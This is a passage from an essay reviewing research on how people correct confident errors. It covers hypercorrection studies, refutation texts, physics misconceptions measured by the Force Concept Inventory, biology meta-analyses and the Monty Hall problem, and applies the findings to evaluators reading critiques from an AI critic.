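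The second explanation, that people tend to make confident errors on topics they know a lot about, could still be right. Someone who is sure of Glasgow probably knows a fair amount about Scotland and has often heard of Edinburgh. They only have to connect a familiar name to the question, while the person who guessed Almaty may be seeing the name Astana for the first time. In *People's Hypercorrection of High Confidence Errors*, Metcalfe and Finn (2011) gave people a second try at some questions before showing them the answer. People were more likely to produce the right answer themselves, or pick it out of several options, after a confident error than after a less confident one. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they had known it all along.

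Sitzman, Rhodes and Tauber (2013), in *Prior knowledge is more predictive of error correction than subjective confidence*, compared the two explanations. After seeing each right answer, 32 students rated from 1 to 7 how far they had known it all along. The gamma correlation between these ratings and later correction was 0.71, compared with 0.27 for confidence. When the researchers put both measures into one statistical model, each extra point on the rating raised the odds of correction by 76% with immediate feedback and 87% with delayed feedback. Confidence made a small separate contribution after delayed feedback, but after immediate feedback they couldn't distinguish its contribution from zero.

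This is good evidence that prior knowledge matters, but it probably understates the effect of confidence. The students rated their knowledge after seeing the answer, when many things seem obvious. Their errors were also mostly guesses, with an average confidence of only about 14 out of 100, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who are sure.

In another experiment, Sitzman and colleagues delayed the feedback by 25 minutes, reasoning that people who had forgotten how confident they were would be less surprised. The delay did not change the hypercorrection effect. This is only weak evidence against the surprise explanation, because someone who still believes that Glasgow is Scotland's capital will be surprised to read "Edinburgh" whether or not they remember their confidence rating. In Butterfield and Metcalfe's data, confidence still predicted correction after they allowed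 for question difficulty, though only weakly. Both mechanisms probably contribute.

If surprise is the main reason people correct confident errors, a critique that contradicts an evaluator's firm belief has an advantage over one that contradicts a hunch. But if the main reason is prior knowledge, that advantage exists only where the evaluator already partly knows the right answer. In Sitzman and colleagues' experiment, students who got immediate feedback corrected 80% of their errors on easy questions and only 26% on hard ones, although they had been about equally unsure of both.

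### After a week

Most of these experiments ended within an hour. Butler, Fazio and Marsh, in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011), asked participants science questions, gave the right answers as feedback, and tested half of them immediately and the other half a week later. After a week, people were still more likely to have corrected their confident errors than their unsure ones, but the confident errors also tended to come back.

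A confident error is easier to correct than a tentative one, but also more likely to return in its old form when the correction fades. Someone who was sure that Glasgow is the capital of Scotland still has that answer ready after forgetting "Edinburgh", whereas someone who only guessed that Almaty is the capital of Kazakhstan may guess anything after forgetting "Astana". This is what we would expect from Kendeou and O'Brien's account of refutation texts, in which the old idea stays in memory and competes with the new one.

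Corrections fade over time. In experiments by Sitzman and colleagues, students who got immediate feedback had corrected 65% of their errors when tested the same day, while another group tested after 48 hours had corrected 51%. The hypercorrection effect, measured by gamma, did not differ reliably between the two groups, so gamma alone would not have revealed the loss.

If confident errors return because people forget the right answer, the natural remedy is to have them recall it soon after the correction and again later. An evaluator could, for example, answer a short question about last month's critique before starting a similar report. Rereading the critique would probably help less, since it requires no recall.

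### Science misconceptions

The capital of Scotland is a single name that nobody's other beliefs depend on. *Refutations in science texts lead to hypercorrection of misconceptions* (Van Loon, Dunlosky and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the hypercorrection effect extends to beliefs about science. In the study, 114 Dutch pupils, aged about 14 and in the highest track of secondary school, marked 16 statements, such as "The brightest stars are the largest stars", as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. They then read a text on every topic, without being told which answers they had got wrong. Half read refutation texts, averaging 126 words, and half read plain texts of about 109 words. They spent less than 40 seconds on a typical text.

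A week later they judged the same statements again and answered open questions, such as why some stars are brighter than others. The table shows how often they got a topic right after starting with a misconception about it. High confidence means a rating of 80% or 100%, and low confidence means 0% or 20%.

| Test and initial confidence | Refutation text | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| True or false, high confidence | 88% | 64% |
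| True or false, low confidence | 92% | 92% |
| Open question, high confidence | 58% | 48% |
| Open question, low confidence | 77% | 73% |

Naming and denying the misconception raised the correction rate for confident misconceptions by 24 points on the true-or-false test but did not raise it for unsure ones. Even so, on both tests and after both kinds of text, pupils corrected confident misconceptions less often than unsure ones. This is the reverse of the hypercorrection effect, which van Loon and colleagues acknowledge they did not replicate. The refutation closed most of this gap on the true-or-false test, which was the easier of the two. When pupils had to explain the right answer, the benefit for confident misconceptions was ten points, which was not reliably larger than the benefit for unsure ones.

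Part of the handicap comes from the true-or-false format. Among pupils who learned nothing, those who guessed wrong have an even chance of guessing right the next time, while those who were sure will give the same wrong answer again. That makes unsure misconceptions look easier to correct than they are. The format can't explain all of the handicap, because guessing helps little on open questions, and confident misconceptions were still 19 points behind on those after refutation texts and 25 points behind after plain texts.

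Van Loon and colleagues suggest that feedback in the earlier experiments came immediately and only after errors, whereas their pupils read about all 16 topics some time after answering. Delay seems an unlikely cause, because Sitzman and colleagues and the dissertation *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010) both found that delaying feedback didn't weaken the effect. It may matter more that nobody told the pupils their answers were wrong. Someone reading a plain text about stars has to notice without help that it conflicts with what they believe, and a confident reader has less reason to look for a conflict.

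The pupils were also poor at telling which misconceptions they still held. When they predicted their test results, they gave themselves about a 54% chance of being right on the true-or-false items they later got wrong, and about 60% on those they got right. When choosing texts to reread, they picked only a third of those that had failed to correct their misconceptions. Refutation texts improved neither their predictions nor their choices. An evaluator who feels that a critique has corrected a misconception may therefore still hold it.

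Explanations from AI systems may well produce that feeling. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a study of language models as tutors, people who received an explanation after an error rated the feedback 0.45 standard deviations more effective than people who received only the right answer, and thought they had learned more. These are the learners' impressions, and van Loon's pupils show that such impressions can match only loosely what someone has learned.

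The hypercorrection effect has held up fairly well in other studies. Metcalfe and Eich (2019) list about ten papers that found it, one as early as 1976. *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) found it in an introductory college horticulture course. In *On Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks*, the effect was smaller in older adults, but only because they were better than young adults at correcting errors they were unsure about. According to The Learning Scientists' *Confident and Wrong*, an article for teachers, Corral and Carpenter found that students could apply what they learned from corrections to new contexts. Van Loon's experiment is the exception, but its materials come closest to what an evaluator reads.

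### An answer key and a critic

A critique from an AI system can meet some of the conditions under which people correct confident errors so readily. It can be short. It can also concern the evaluator's own verdict directly, which van Loon's texts did not, and it can supply the right answer. The last point is important, because people learn little from hearing only that they are wrong, according to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of how testing can help doctors keep up their knowledge. (The bare denials that worked in Lithander's experiment concerned statements that were either true or false, so "false" was already the right answer.)

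A critique of a single factual error, such as the analyst's mistake about the grade column in the first section, may meet nearly all of the conditions. If the critic quotes the documentation, the analyst will be surprised, see at once that it settles the matter, and probably remember it.

The prior-knowledge mechanism can't help correct her principle about controls, because she doesn't half know the right answer. The critique may still surprise her and get her full attention, but she can use that attention to look for the critic's mistake. Participants in the trivia experiments had little reason to look for mistakes, because they assumed the experimenter's answer key was right.

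Rich, Van Loon and colleagues (2016) point out that a correction may help only if the reader believes it. People treat their own confidence differently when they have no answer key. In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, people made a series of linked decisions and had to catch their own errors. High confidence in a wrong first decision made them persist in it, while low confidence helped them notice and correct it. An evaluator who has to work out whether a critic is right is probably somewhere between having an answer key and having to catch errors alone. The later section on AI debates gives figures on how judges at different levels of confidence responded to an argument.

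A critic with a good track record might gain some of an answer key's authority, but that would make its mistakes more dangerous. In an experiment in *Memory and truth*, Metcalfe and Eich gave some participants false answers as feedback. The more confident people had been in an error, the more likely they were to produce the false answer later, with a gamma of 0.40, compared with 0.26 when the feedback was true. So the hypercorrection effect doesn't depend on the correction being true. Among people who had been right and then received a false answer, confidence made no detectable difference to whether they produced it, but only 16 people provided data for that comparison. The comparison also doesn't give a harmful reversal rate, since someone can repeat an answer without believing it.

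In Butterfield and Metcalfe's 2001 trivia data, people were right on 89% of the questions they answered with high confidence. Suppose an equally reliable evaluator gives 100 confident verdicts, of which 89 are right. A critic objects to all 11 wrong verdicts and to nine of the right ones. An evaluator who accepts every objection ends up with 91 right verdicts, a gain of two, but nine of the 20 changes make a right verdict wrong. If the critic had objected to 12 right verdicts instead of nine, the evaluator would have done better to ignore every objection.

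## Students who keep pre-Newtonian ideas about force

Most of the corrections described so far took a few minutes, and many dealt with errors about isolated facts. Physics teachers spend weeks trying to correct a framework belief, that a moving object must have a force pushing it along. Their students hear the right account from an expert they have reason to trust, solve problems with it and sit an exam on it, but many still hold the old belief when the course ends.

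### A ball on its way up

Physics teachers often test for this belief with the *Force Concept Inventory* (FCI), a multiple-choice test of Newton's ideas about force and motion that came out in 1992. A question in its style might be:

> A juggler throws a ball straight up. The ball has left her hand and is still rising. Ignoring air resistance, which forces act on it?
>
> A. Gravity, and a larger upward force from the throw.
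>
> B. Gravity, and an upward force from the throw that is exactly as large.
>
> C. Only an upward force from the throw, until the ball reaches the top.
>
> D. Only gravity.
>
> E. No force at all, until the ball starts to fall.

The right answer is D. The hand can push the ball only while touching it. After that the ball keeps rising because, by Newton's first law, an object keeps its speed and direction unless a force changes them. The only force left is gravity, which pulls the ball down the whole time, so the ball slows, stops for an instant and then speeds up on the way down.

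Someone who believes that motion needs a force will probably choose A, because the ball is moving up and so something must be pushing it up. *Saying the wrong thing* (Muller, Bewes and colleagues, 2008) describes the rest of the reasoning, in which the force from the throw stays with the ball and fades until it equals gravity at the top, after which gravity pulls the ball down. This explanation is wrong, but it predicts exactly what the student sees, so watching more balls will never contradict it. Pushing a sofa also seems to confirm the belief, because the sofa stops as soon as you stop pushing and it is easy to overlook the friction. In Occidental College's *science fact or fiction*, the psychologist Andrew Shtulman says that children see moving and resting objects as completely different things, although for a physicist they aren't different at all.

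The wrong answers on the FCI are designed to attract such students. They were drawn from interviews, so a student with the misconception finds their own opinion among the options and has little reason to hesitate. Random guessing on five-option questions gives a score of 20%, but Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, points out that a student who thinks in completely non-Newtonian terms may score lower. A score well below 20% is therefore a sign that the student holds a false belief and doesn't merely lack knowledge.

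Students don't rate their confidence when they take the FCI, so most research on physics teaching doesn't measure how sure they are. The closest evidence comes from *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011), in which 65 undergraduates judged statements about ten areas of science. They got only half of the counterintuitive statements about mechanics right. Across all ten areas, their average confidence was 4.1 out of 5, and the rating they chose most often was "100% certain". Shtulman and Valcarcel didn't analyse the ratings further, so we can't tell how sure the students were when they were wrong.

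### What a physics course changes

In 1985, Halloun and Hestenes published results from tests given to students at Arizona State University before and after introductory physics courses. They concluded that ordinary teaching changed the students' common-sense beliefs about motion only a little. Four professors with very different styles got much the same results.

Hake later collected scores on the FCI, or on an earlier test by Halloun and Hestenes, from 62 courses with 6,542 students in high schools, colleges and universities. To compare classes that had started at different levels, he used the *normalized gain*:

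normalized gain = (post − pre) ÷ (100 − pre),

where *pre* and *post* are the class's average percentage scores before and after the course. It is the share of the possible improvement that the class achieved.

Hake called a course traditional if it relied mainly on lectures, recipe-style labs, and exams with standard problems. In interactive courses, students spent a substantial part of the time on activities that gave them immediate feedback through discussion with peers or an instructor. The last column below shows the final score of a class that starts at 45% and makes the average gain.

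| | Courses | Students | Average normalized gain | From 45% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 14 | 2,084 | 0.23 | 58% |
| Interactive | 48 | 4,458 | 0.48 | 71% |

A class that starts at 45% has 55 points left to gain. With average gains, it ends at 45 + 0.23 × 55 ≈ 58% after a traditional course and at 45 + 0.48 × 55 ≈ 71% after an interactive one. No traditional course reached a gain of 0.3, and none of the 62 courses reached 0.7. Interactive teaching roughly doubled the average gain, but the average interactive class still missed about half of the possible improvement.

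The normalized gain is closely related to the correction rate. With *w* (the share wrong at the start), *c* (the correction rate) and *h* (the harmful reversal rate) now counted in answers instead of people,

normalized gain = *c* − *h* × (1 − *w*) ÷ *w*.

In the class that starts at 45%, *w* is 0.55. If no student changed a right answer to a wrong one, the interactive course corrected 48% of the wrong answers. If students changed one in ten of their right answers to wrong ones, the interactive course must have corrected 56% and the traditional course 31%. As with the refutation texts, the published averages give only a minimum for the correction rate.

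Hake asked for data at talks and on mailing lists, and teachers with poor results had less reason to send them in. He acknowledges this bias, and does so again in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*. A biased sample is good enough for his aim, which was to find out whether interactive teaching can do much better than lectures, but not for estimating what a typical interactive course achieves. The students also weren't randomly assigned to courses, and teachers who redesign a course may be better teachers anyway.

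*Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues, 2016) gathered results published between 1995 and 2014 on the FCI and a similar test, the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation (FMCE). It covers about 45,000 students in about 600 college and university classes in the United States and Canada. Interactive classes again had significantly higher gains on both tests. Class size, type of institution, students' admission-test scores and the class's starting level made no detectable difference to the gain. Gains still varied a lot among classes with the same kind of teaching. Von Korff and colleagues suspect this is because some teachers used the methods better or for longer.

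They also warn that researchers may have published only their better results. But the collection includes at least one poor result, from a class that did worse on the test after the course than before it.

The figure can vary a lot between courses. At Michigan State University, according to *P³* (2016), 160 students in a redesigned course had an average gain of 0.60 on the FMCE, compared with 0.10 to 0.35 in the university's traditional lectures. *Sixteen years of Collaborative Learning through Active Sense-making in Physics* (2012) reports a gain of 0.39 for 898 students at the University of California, Davis, who had started at 31% and spent only about three weeks on force and motion. In *Introduction of interactive learning into French university physics classrooms* (2013), the average gain was more than twice as high in interactive classes, but whether the difference was statistically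 significant depended on the method of analysis.

Students who get the ball question wrong can often still pass the exam. Von Korff and colleagues cite studies in which many students did well on quantitative problems but had trouble with conceptual questions. A student can calculate how high the ball will go by putting numbers into the right formula while believing that the throw is still pushing it. Similarly, an evaluator might recite the rule from a critique but keep judging reports by the old one.

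### Videos that include the wrong idea

Interactive courses differ from lectures in many ways at once, so surveys of courses can't show which difference matters. Muller and colleagues isolated one difference, whether students hear their misconceptions discussed. They randomly assigned first-year physics students at the University of Sydney to one of four online videos on Newton's first two laws. All four videos contained the same correct physics and used the same examples, including a juggler's ball. The 364 students in the final analysis answered the same 26 questions, nearly all from the FMCE and the FCI, just before and just after watching.

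| Video | Content | Length (min:s) | Average gain, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposition | Concise correct explanation | 7:02 | 1.77 |
| Extended exposition | The same, plus interesting material that wasn't on the test | 11:22 | 2.41 |
| Refutation | The same explanation, plus common misconceptions stated and refuted | 9:33 | 4.41 |
| Dialogue | A student voices the misconceptions and a tutor discusses them with him | 11:22 | 4.77 |

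The refutation and dialogue videos, which included the misconceptions, produced much larger gains than the two expositions. Extra time can't explain this, because the extended exposition was as long as the dialogue and longer than the refutation. Their effect sizes relative to the concise exposition were 0.79 for the refutation and 0.83 for the dialogue, about twice the average advantage of a refutation text over a plain one.

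Students had typically started with about eight right answers, so the concise exposition achieved roughly a tenth of the possible improvement and the dialogue about a quarter. The dialogue achieved as much as Hake's traditional courses did over their full length, but the comparison favors the video because Muller and colleagues tested students immediately after it and not again later, and the video had directly stated the answers to 12 of the 26 questions. Even after watching, the median student in the stream for students with little previous physics teaching got only 23% of the questions right.

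The dialogue presented the misconceptions as the student's sincere opinions and corrected them only later in the conversation, without first warning viewers that they were wrong. This did not seem to confuse viewers who already knew the physics. Among the students who had done best in school physics, those who watched the dialogue or the refutation gained at least as much on average as those who watched the concise exposition. Some students may still have given up right answers, which the averages would not show.

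Students in Muller's 2008 experiment never rated their confidence, so the experiment can't show that clear videos make students more confident. His research nevertheless has a reputation for showing that such videos raise confidence without improving understanding. According to THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (2015), students did report putting more mental effort into a dialogue video than into an expository one. Someone watching a smooth explanation may not notice that it contradicts their beliefs, like van Loon's pupils reading plain texts about the stars. If so, evaluators who call a critique clear and easy to follow may not have changed their minds.

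### How large the effects are in biology

Biology teachers have tried many of the same methods on misconceptions such as the belief that plants get their food from the soil. *Thirty years of conceptual change research in biology* (Aleknavičiūtė, Lehtinen and Södervik, 2023) reviewed 96 studies of such attempts. It pooled the results of 33 studies, with 3,841 participants, that compared a method designed to change misconceptions with traditional teaching.

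The average effect was a Hedges' *g* of 0.75, meaning that a random student given the special teaching would outscore a random student given the traditional teaching about 70% of the time. Refutation texts had the largest average effect of any single method, at 0.81. This is about twice their advantage in the two meta-analyses covered earlier, but those compared refutation texts with other texts on the same subject, which is a harder comparison than ordinary lessons.

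But the effect depended heavily on how many people took part:

| Size of study | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Up to 60 participants | 1.10 |
| 61 to 120 | 0.75 |
| More than 120 | 0.27 |

The eight largest studies give an effect of 0.27, which lowers the 70% figure to 58%. Small and medium-sized studies with poor results were missing from the collection, a sign of publication bias. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues conclude that the true average is probably somewhat lower than 0.75. Judging by the large studies, it may be much lower, although smaller studies may also show larger effects because researchers teach better when they have only one or two classes.

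The effect was also smaller in higher education (0.40) than in upper secondary school (0.89). University students are the most similar of these groups to professional evaluators, so 0.40 is the better guide. However, it comes from only ten studies, with the same problem of missing results.

A further weakness is that all 96 studies were meant to change misconceptions, but the tests in 39% of them mostly measured whether students had learned additional facts. This distinction is hard to apply. When two of the reviewers independently classified a sample of the studies, they at first agreed on only about two-thirds of them. Surprisingly, the average effect was larger in studies that measured a change in the underlying ideas (0.83) than in those that measured added knowledge (0.53), though the difference could be due to chance. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues suggest the effect was larger because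 tests aimed at particular misconceptions were closer to what the students had just been taught.

Only 16% of the studies included a delayed test, and nearly half had no control group, so despite decades of research on teaching methods, we know fairly little about how long the changes last.

### Theories or fragments

Knowing what sort of belief a student has would help in choosing an explanation, but researchers disagree about what sort it is. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues cite a review of 245 articles that counted 86 models of conceptual change. The main dispute is whether a belief such as "motion needs a force" is part of a coherent theory or something the student puts together on the spot.

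The psychologist Stella Vosniadou thinks children build coherent models from everyday experience and fit them into a broader framework of assumptions about what exists and how one can know it. In Chi's account of categories, introduced in the first section, the wrong answer also comes from something more general. On these views, a student who thinks there is a force in the rising ball is applying a general idea and should think the same of a sliding puck and a flying arrow.

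Andrea diSessa, who studied how students learn physics, thinks they start with a loose collection of simple intuitions, which he calls phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. Examples are that more effort gives more result, and that effects die away by themselves. Different situations bring different p-prims to mind, so the same student might find a force in a rising ball but none in a spaceship drifting with its engines off.

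If students have theories, an explanation should state the theory, show where it fails and provide a better one. When it works, it should also change the student's answers about pucks and arrows. But the student may fit the correction into the old theory and end up with what Vosniadou calls a synthetic model. For example, a student who had chosen answer C might learn that gravity acts on the ball all the way up, add gravity to the upward force and switch to answer A, while still thinking the throw is pushing the ball.

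If students have fragments, there is no general theory to refute, and they may not recognise their own thinking in the theory that the explanation is meant to refute. A better approach is to start from a correct intuition they already have. In the dialogue video, the tutor asks whether the juggler's hand can still put a force on the ball after letting go. The student sees that it can't, but still wonders how the ball can be going up without a force. Muller and colleagues based parts of this script on interviews with a student that diSessa had published. This kind of explanation needs several different examples, because a student who understands the ball may still be wrong about the arrow.

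The teaching experiments don't settle the dispute. The refutation video contradicted the misconception directly, while the dialogue built the right answer from the student's own thinking, and they worked about equally well. Differences between biology topics give Chi's account some support. Teaching had a very large effect on ideas about the circulatory system (1.68), where students usually have to repair only a mental model, and smaller effects on evolution (0.70) and photosynthesis (0.51), which Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues think require a more fundamental change. However, the circulatory figure comes from only three studies, and the effect was nearly as large for genetics (1.32, also from three studies), which isn't obviously an easy topic.

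Both descriptions may be right about different people. A critic could find out which fits a particular evaluator by asking for a verdict on two or three other cases before explaining anything. Suppose the analyst from the first section would also hold constant each employee's current department and number of promotions, because she believes more controls are always fairer. She is then applying a principle, and the critic has to address it. If she would leave those out and had included job grade only because pay analyses usually include it, explaining why grade is a problem in this analysis may be enough.

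### Old ideas that survive beside new ones

Someone who has learned and believes the correct account may still have the old idea. Shtulman and Valcarcel tested for this by having students judge 200 statements as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. Intuition and science agree on some of these statements and conflict on similar ones, and the study compared the two kinds. For example, everyone can accept that a moving bullet loses speed. The statement that it loses force is false, but it sounds true to someone who thinks the gun gave the bullet a force.

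| Subject | Right when intuition agrees | Right when it conflicts | Time when it agrees | Time when it conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 4.00 s | 4.15 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 3.80 s | 3.97 s |
| Thermodynamics | 85% | 61% | 3.59 s | 4.15 s |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 2.83 s | 3.35 s |
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 3.53 s | 4.13 s |

In all ten subjects, students were less accurate when intuition and science conflicted. They were also slower, although the difference in time for mechanics and inheritance could have been due to chance. When Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only right answers, the delay in mechanics was statistically significant. According to Scientific American, they published a larger version of the study in 2012, with 150 students.

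The delays before right answers are better evidence that an old idea survives beside a new one than the low accuracy in mechanics is. Guessing would also get half of a set of true-or-false statements right, and many of these students had probably never given up the old idea. By contrast, a student who correctly says that 1/13 is greater than 1/30 presumably learned this years ago, but may still have to suppress the thought that 30 is more than 13. The comparison could also just take longer to work out, so the case for coexistence depends on how many subjects show the same pattern.

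Long experience doesn't seem to remove the conflict. Shtulman and Harrington tested 104 younger adults and 48 older ones, aged 65 on average, and concluded that intuitive theories persist more than four decades after people learn the science that contradicts them. Shtulman and Young review similar findings with professional scientists in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (2024). Science professors are more accurate than other people, but they too are slower and less accurate with statements such as "air is composed of matter" than with "rocks are composed of matter". Professional biologists take longer to confirm that plants are alive than that animals are. Physicists working under time pressure tend to accept some explanations that give nature a purpose, such as the claim that the earth has an ozone layer to protect it from ultraviolet light.

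Shtulman and Young caution that many of these scientists weren't experts on what they had to judge. A physicist who studies string theory may think about the ozone layer no more often than anyone else. The findings therefore don't show that specialists struggle with old intuitions within their own specialty. They are still relevant to evaluators, who often review work somewhat outside their own field.

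Shtulman and Young then tried to reduce the conflict. In one experiment, they showed 100 undergraduates pictures between statements. Before statements about weight, for example, some students saw force diagrams and others saw everyday pictures of dumbbells and scales. The scientific pictures made students more accurate on counterintuitive statements than the everyday pictures did, but no faster. In a second experiment, 138 undergraduates took a tutorial that explained the science and refuted common misconceptions. They also became more accurate but no faster. Shtulman and Young infer that the intuitive answer still came to mind alongside the scientific one, but that students had learned to prefer the scientific one.

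If this also happens to evaluators, a critique can correct a misconception without making the next verdict any easier. The analyst who now knows when not to hold a variable constant may still feel that adding a control makes an analysis fairer, and she will need time to overrule that feeling. A reminder on the review form to check whether the course could have changed each variable might help her, as the diagrams helped the students. If she has to approve 20 reports in an afternoon, she is more likely to fall back on the old principle.

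## Two mathematical errors: the Monty Hall problem and Voevodsky's theorem

A physics student can blame the apparatus for an unwelcome result, but anyone who accepts the assumptions and each step of a valid mathematical argument has to accept its conclusion. Explanation should therefore work well against confident mistakes in mathematics, and it does work fairly well with short logic puzzles. But eminent mathematicians have refused to believe correct arguments, one of them for 15 years.

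### Three doors

A contestant on a game show faces three closed doors. A car is behind one and a goat is behind each of the others. She picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other two doors to show a goat, and then lets her switch to the other closed door. Should she switch?

Most people think it makes no difference, because two doors are left and the car could be behind either. In fact, switching wins two times out of three. The car is equally likely to be behind each door at the start, so there are three equally likely cases:

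| Car is behind | Host opens | If she stays | If she switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or door 3 | Wins | Loses |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | Loses | Wins |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | Loses | Wins |

In *Which Door has the Cadillac?*, a column for decision scientists, Vazsonyi (2003) gives a shorter argument. Suppose two friends play as a team, and one always stays while the other always switches. Exactly one of them wins each game. The friend who stays wins only when the first guess was right, which is a third of the time, so the friend who switches wins the other two-thirds.

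Once the host has opened door 3, the two cases left in the table are no longer equally likely. Someone who believes that two closed doors must be equally likely may still object, fairly, that the last row is now impossible, which leaves one case where staying wins and one where switching wins. We can see why those cases differ in likelihood by imagining 300 games in which the contestant always picks door 1 and the host tosses a coin when he has a choice of doors.

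| Car is behind | Games | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Door 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Door 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The host opens door 3 in 150 games. The car is behind door 2 in 100 of those and behind door 1 in 50, so switching wins two-thirds of the time.

The belief in equal odds fails here because it doesn't account for how the host chose the door. If he had forgotten where the car was, opened door 3 at random and happened to find a goat, the two closed doors would be equally likely. He would have opened door 3 in 50 of the 100 games with the car behind door 1, and in 50 of the 100 with the car behind door 2. The puzzle doesn't explain this. In *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)*, Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson (2015) point out that people have to infer the relevant probabilities, which most problems of this kind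 don't require. Like the analyst's principle about control variables, the belief in equal odds is right in many ordinary cases and fails without warning in others.

### Explaining the answer and playing the game

The statistician Steve Selvin published the Monty Hall problem in 1975, and colleagues disputed his solution, according to Chance's *Monty Hall and the ‘Leibniz Illusion’*. It became famous in 1990, when the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave the right answer in a magazine. Vazsonyi describes how she explained it, printed angry letters from four people with PhDs, explained it differently, and then printed letters from five more. The letters show that some highly educated people rejected a correct explanation. We can't use them to estimate what share of mistaken readers changed their minds, because readers convinced by the explanation had little reason to write.

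*Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reviews 26 articles on why people get the problem wrong and what might help. It reports that 79% to 87% of people in different countries stay with their first door. They aren't necessarily sure that staying is better, because someone who thinks the odds are equal has no reason to switch, and would probably feel worse about switching away from the car than about never having picked it.

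More education may not help much. *Inhibitory control in a notorious brain teaser* (2015) started from the idea that the belief in equal odds gets stronger with age and with training in statistics, and found that this belief strongly hindered older participants in solving the problem. Training might strengthen the belief because statistics courses begin with coins, dice and cards, where the outcomes are equally likely.

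Many people still stay with their first door after repeated rounds of the game, according to a review by Saenen and colleagues, even though playing many times should show them that their belief leads to losses. In two experiments included in the review, Franco-Watkins, Derks and Dougherty had students play 30 rounds of an equivalent card game before giving them the problem itself. The practice made the students more likely to switch but didn't improve their understanding of the odds.

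In another experiment, summarised in ScienceGate's *monty hall dilemma*, people and other animals played a wordless computer version and quickly learned to switch. But the people went back to staying with their first door when the researchers gave them the usual written problem. The two studies differ on whether the habit of switching carries over to the written problem. In both studies, people seemed not to learn why switching works.

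Measuring understanding is difficult, though. Saenen and colleagues warn that someone may know the odds are one-third and two-thirds without knowing why. They also caution that nearly all of the studies measured only choices or stated odds, and name one exception, in which students had to explain the answer.

### How Paul Erdős changed his mind

The best-known person to reject the answer was Paul Erdős, one of the most famous mathematicians of the 20th century and an expert on probability. According to his friend Andrew Vazsonyi (1999), who wrote the column about the two players, Erdős heard about the problem and its solution while visiting him in 1995. "No, that is impossible," Erdős said, "it should make no difference."

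Vazsonyi showed Erdős the decision tree he used to teach the problem to undergraduates, a diagram with a branch for each possible event and its probability. Erdős wasn't convinced and asked for a straightforward explanation, which Vazsonyi didn't have. An hour later Erdős came back, irritated, and demanded to know the reason for switching. Vazsonyi then ran a computer simulation of 100,000 games, in which players who switched won about two-thirds of the time.

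Vazsonyi wrote two accounts of what happened next. In the 1999 account, Erdős complained that he still didn't understand the reason but was "reluctantly convinced" that Vazsonyi was right. In the undated *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes’ Theorem*, Vazsonyi says only that the simulation convinced Erdős. Both accounts end with a phone call a few days later, in which Erdős said the mathematician Ron Graham had explained the answer and he now understood it. Erdős passed on the explanation, but Vazsonyi couldn't follow it.

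Popular versions of the story make Erdős look more stubborn than this. According to Coding Horror's *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, he rejected a formal mathematical proof. Vazsonyi mentions only the decision tree, and he admitted in 2003 that he had trusted it without any real insight into the problem. So Erdős rejected a calculation from someone who couldn't explain why it gave the right answer.

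The story comes from a single witness, who wrote it down some years later. If it is accurate, it shows that an expert on probability can hold this misconception, and that a person can accept an answer several days before understanding it. It doesn't show that simulations work better than explanations, because Graham's explanation gave Erdős an understanding that the simulation hadn't. But Erdős may have listened more willingly because he already knew the answer was right.

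A simulation could also help with the training course from the first section. The critic could invent payroll data in which the course raises pay by 5%, entirely by getting people promoted, and run the analyst's method on them. The method would show no effect, and the analyst could check this herself without accepting the critic's argument. She might still say that the real data are different. Even if she accepted that the method had failed, she would need an explanation to know which other variables she shouldn't hold constant.

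### A single argument against a confident answer

Anecdotes about mathematicians can't show how often a correct argument works. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) measured this with logic and number puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the main puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person.

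Most people say we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married. The right answer is yes. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she isn't, then Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

Participants answered the puzzle, rated their confidence and gave a reason. They then read another participant's short argument against their answer and could change it. The argument contained no sign of expertise or confidence. Participants who had answered correctly read an argument for the tempting wrong answer. The first experiment used three number puzzles, and each student could contribute up to three answers, so the first row of the table counts answers, not people.

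| Puzzle and arguments | Wrong at first, corrected | Right at first, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Three number puzzles, one opposing argument | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0 of 35 |
| Paul and Linda, one opposing argument | 65 of 166 (39%) | 0 of 19 |
| Paul and Linda, one argument for each answer | 21 of 50 (42%) | 0 of 5 |
| Paul and Linda, one opposing argument drawn at random | 41 of 83 (49%) | 0 of 20 |

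In the large experiment with 166 wrong answers, 62 of the 65 people who changed their minds could then give a valid reason for the right answer. They evidently understood the argument and hadn't just deferred to another participant.

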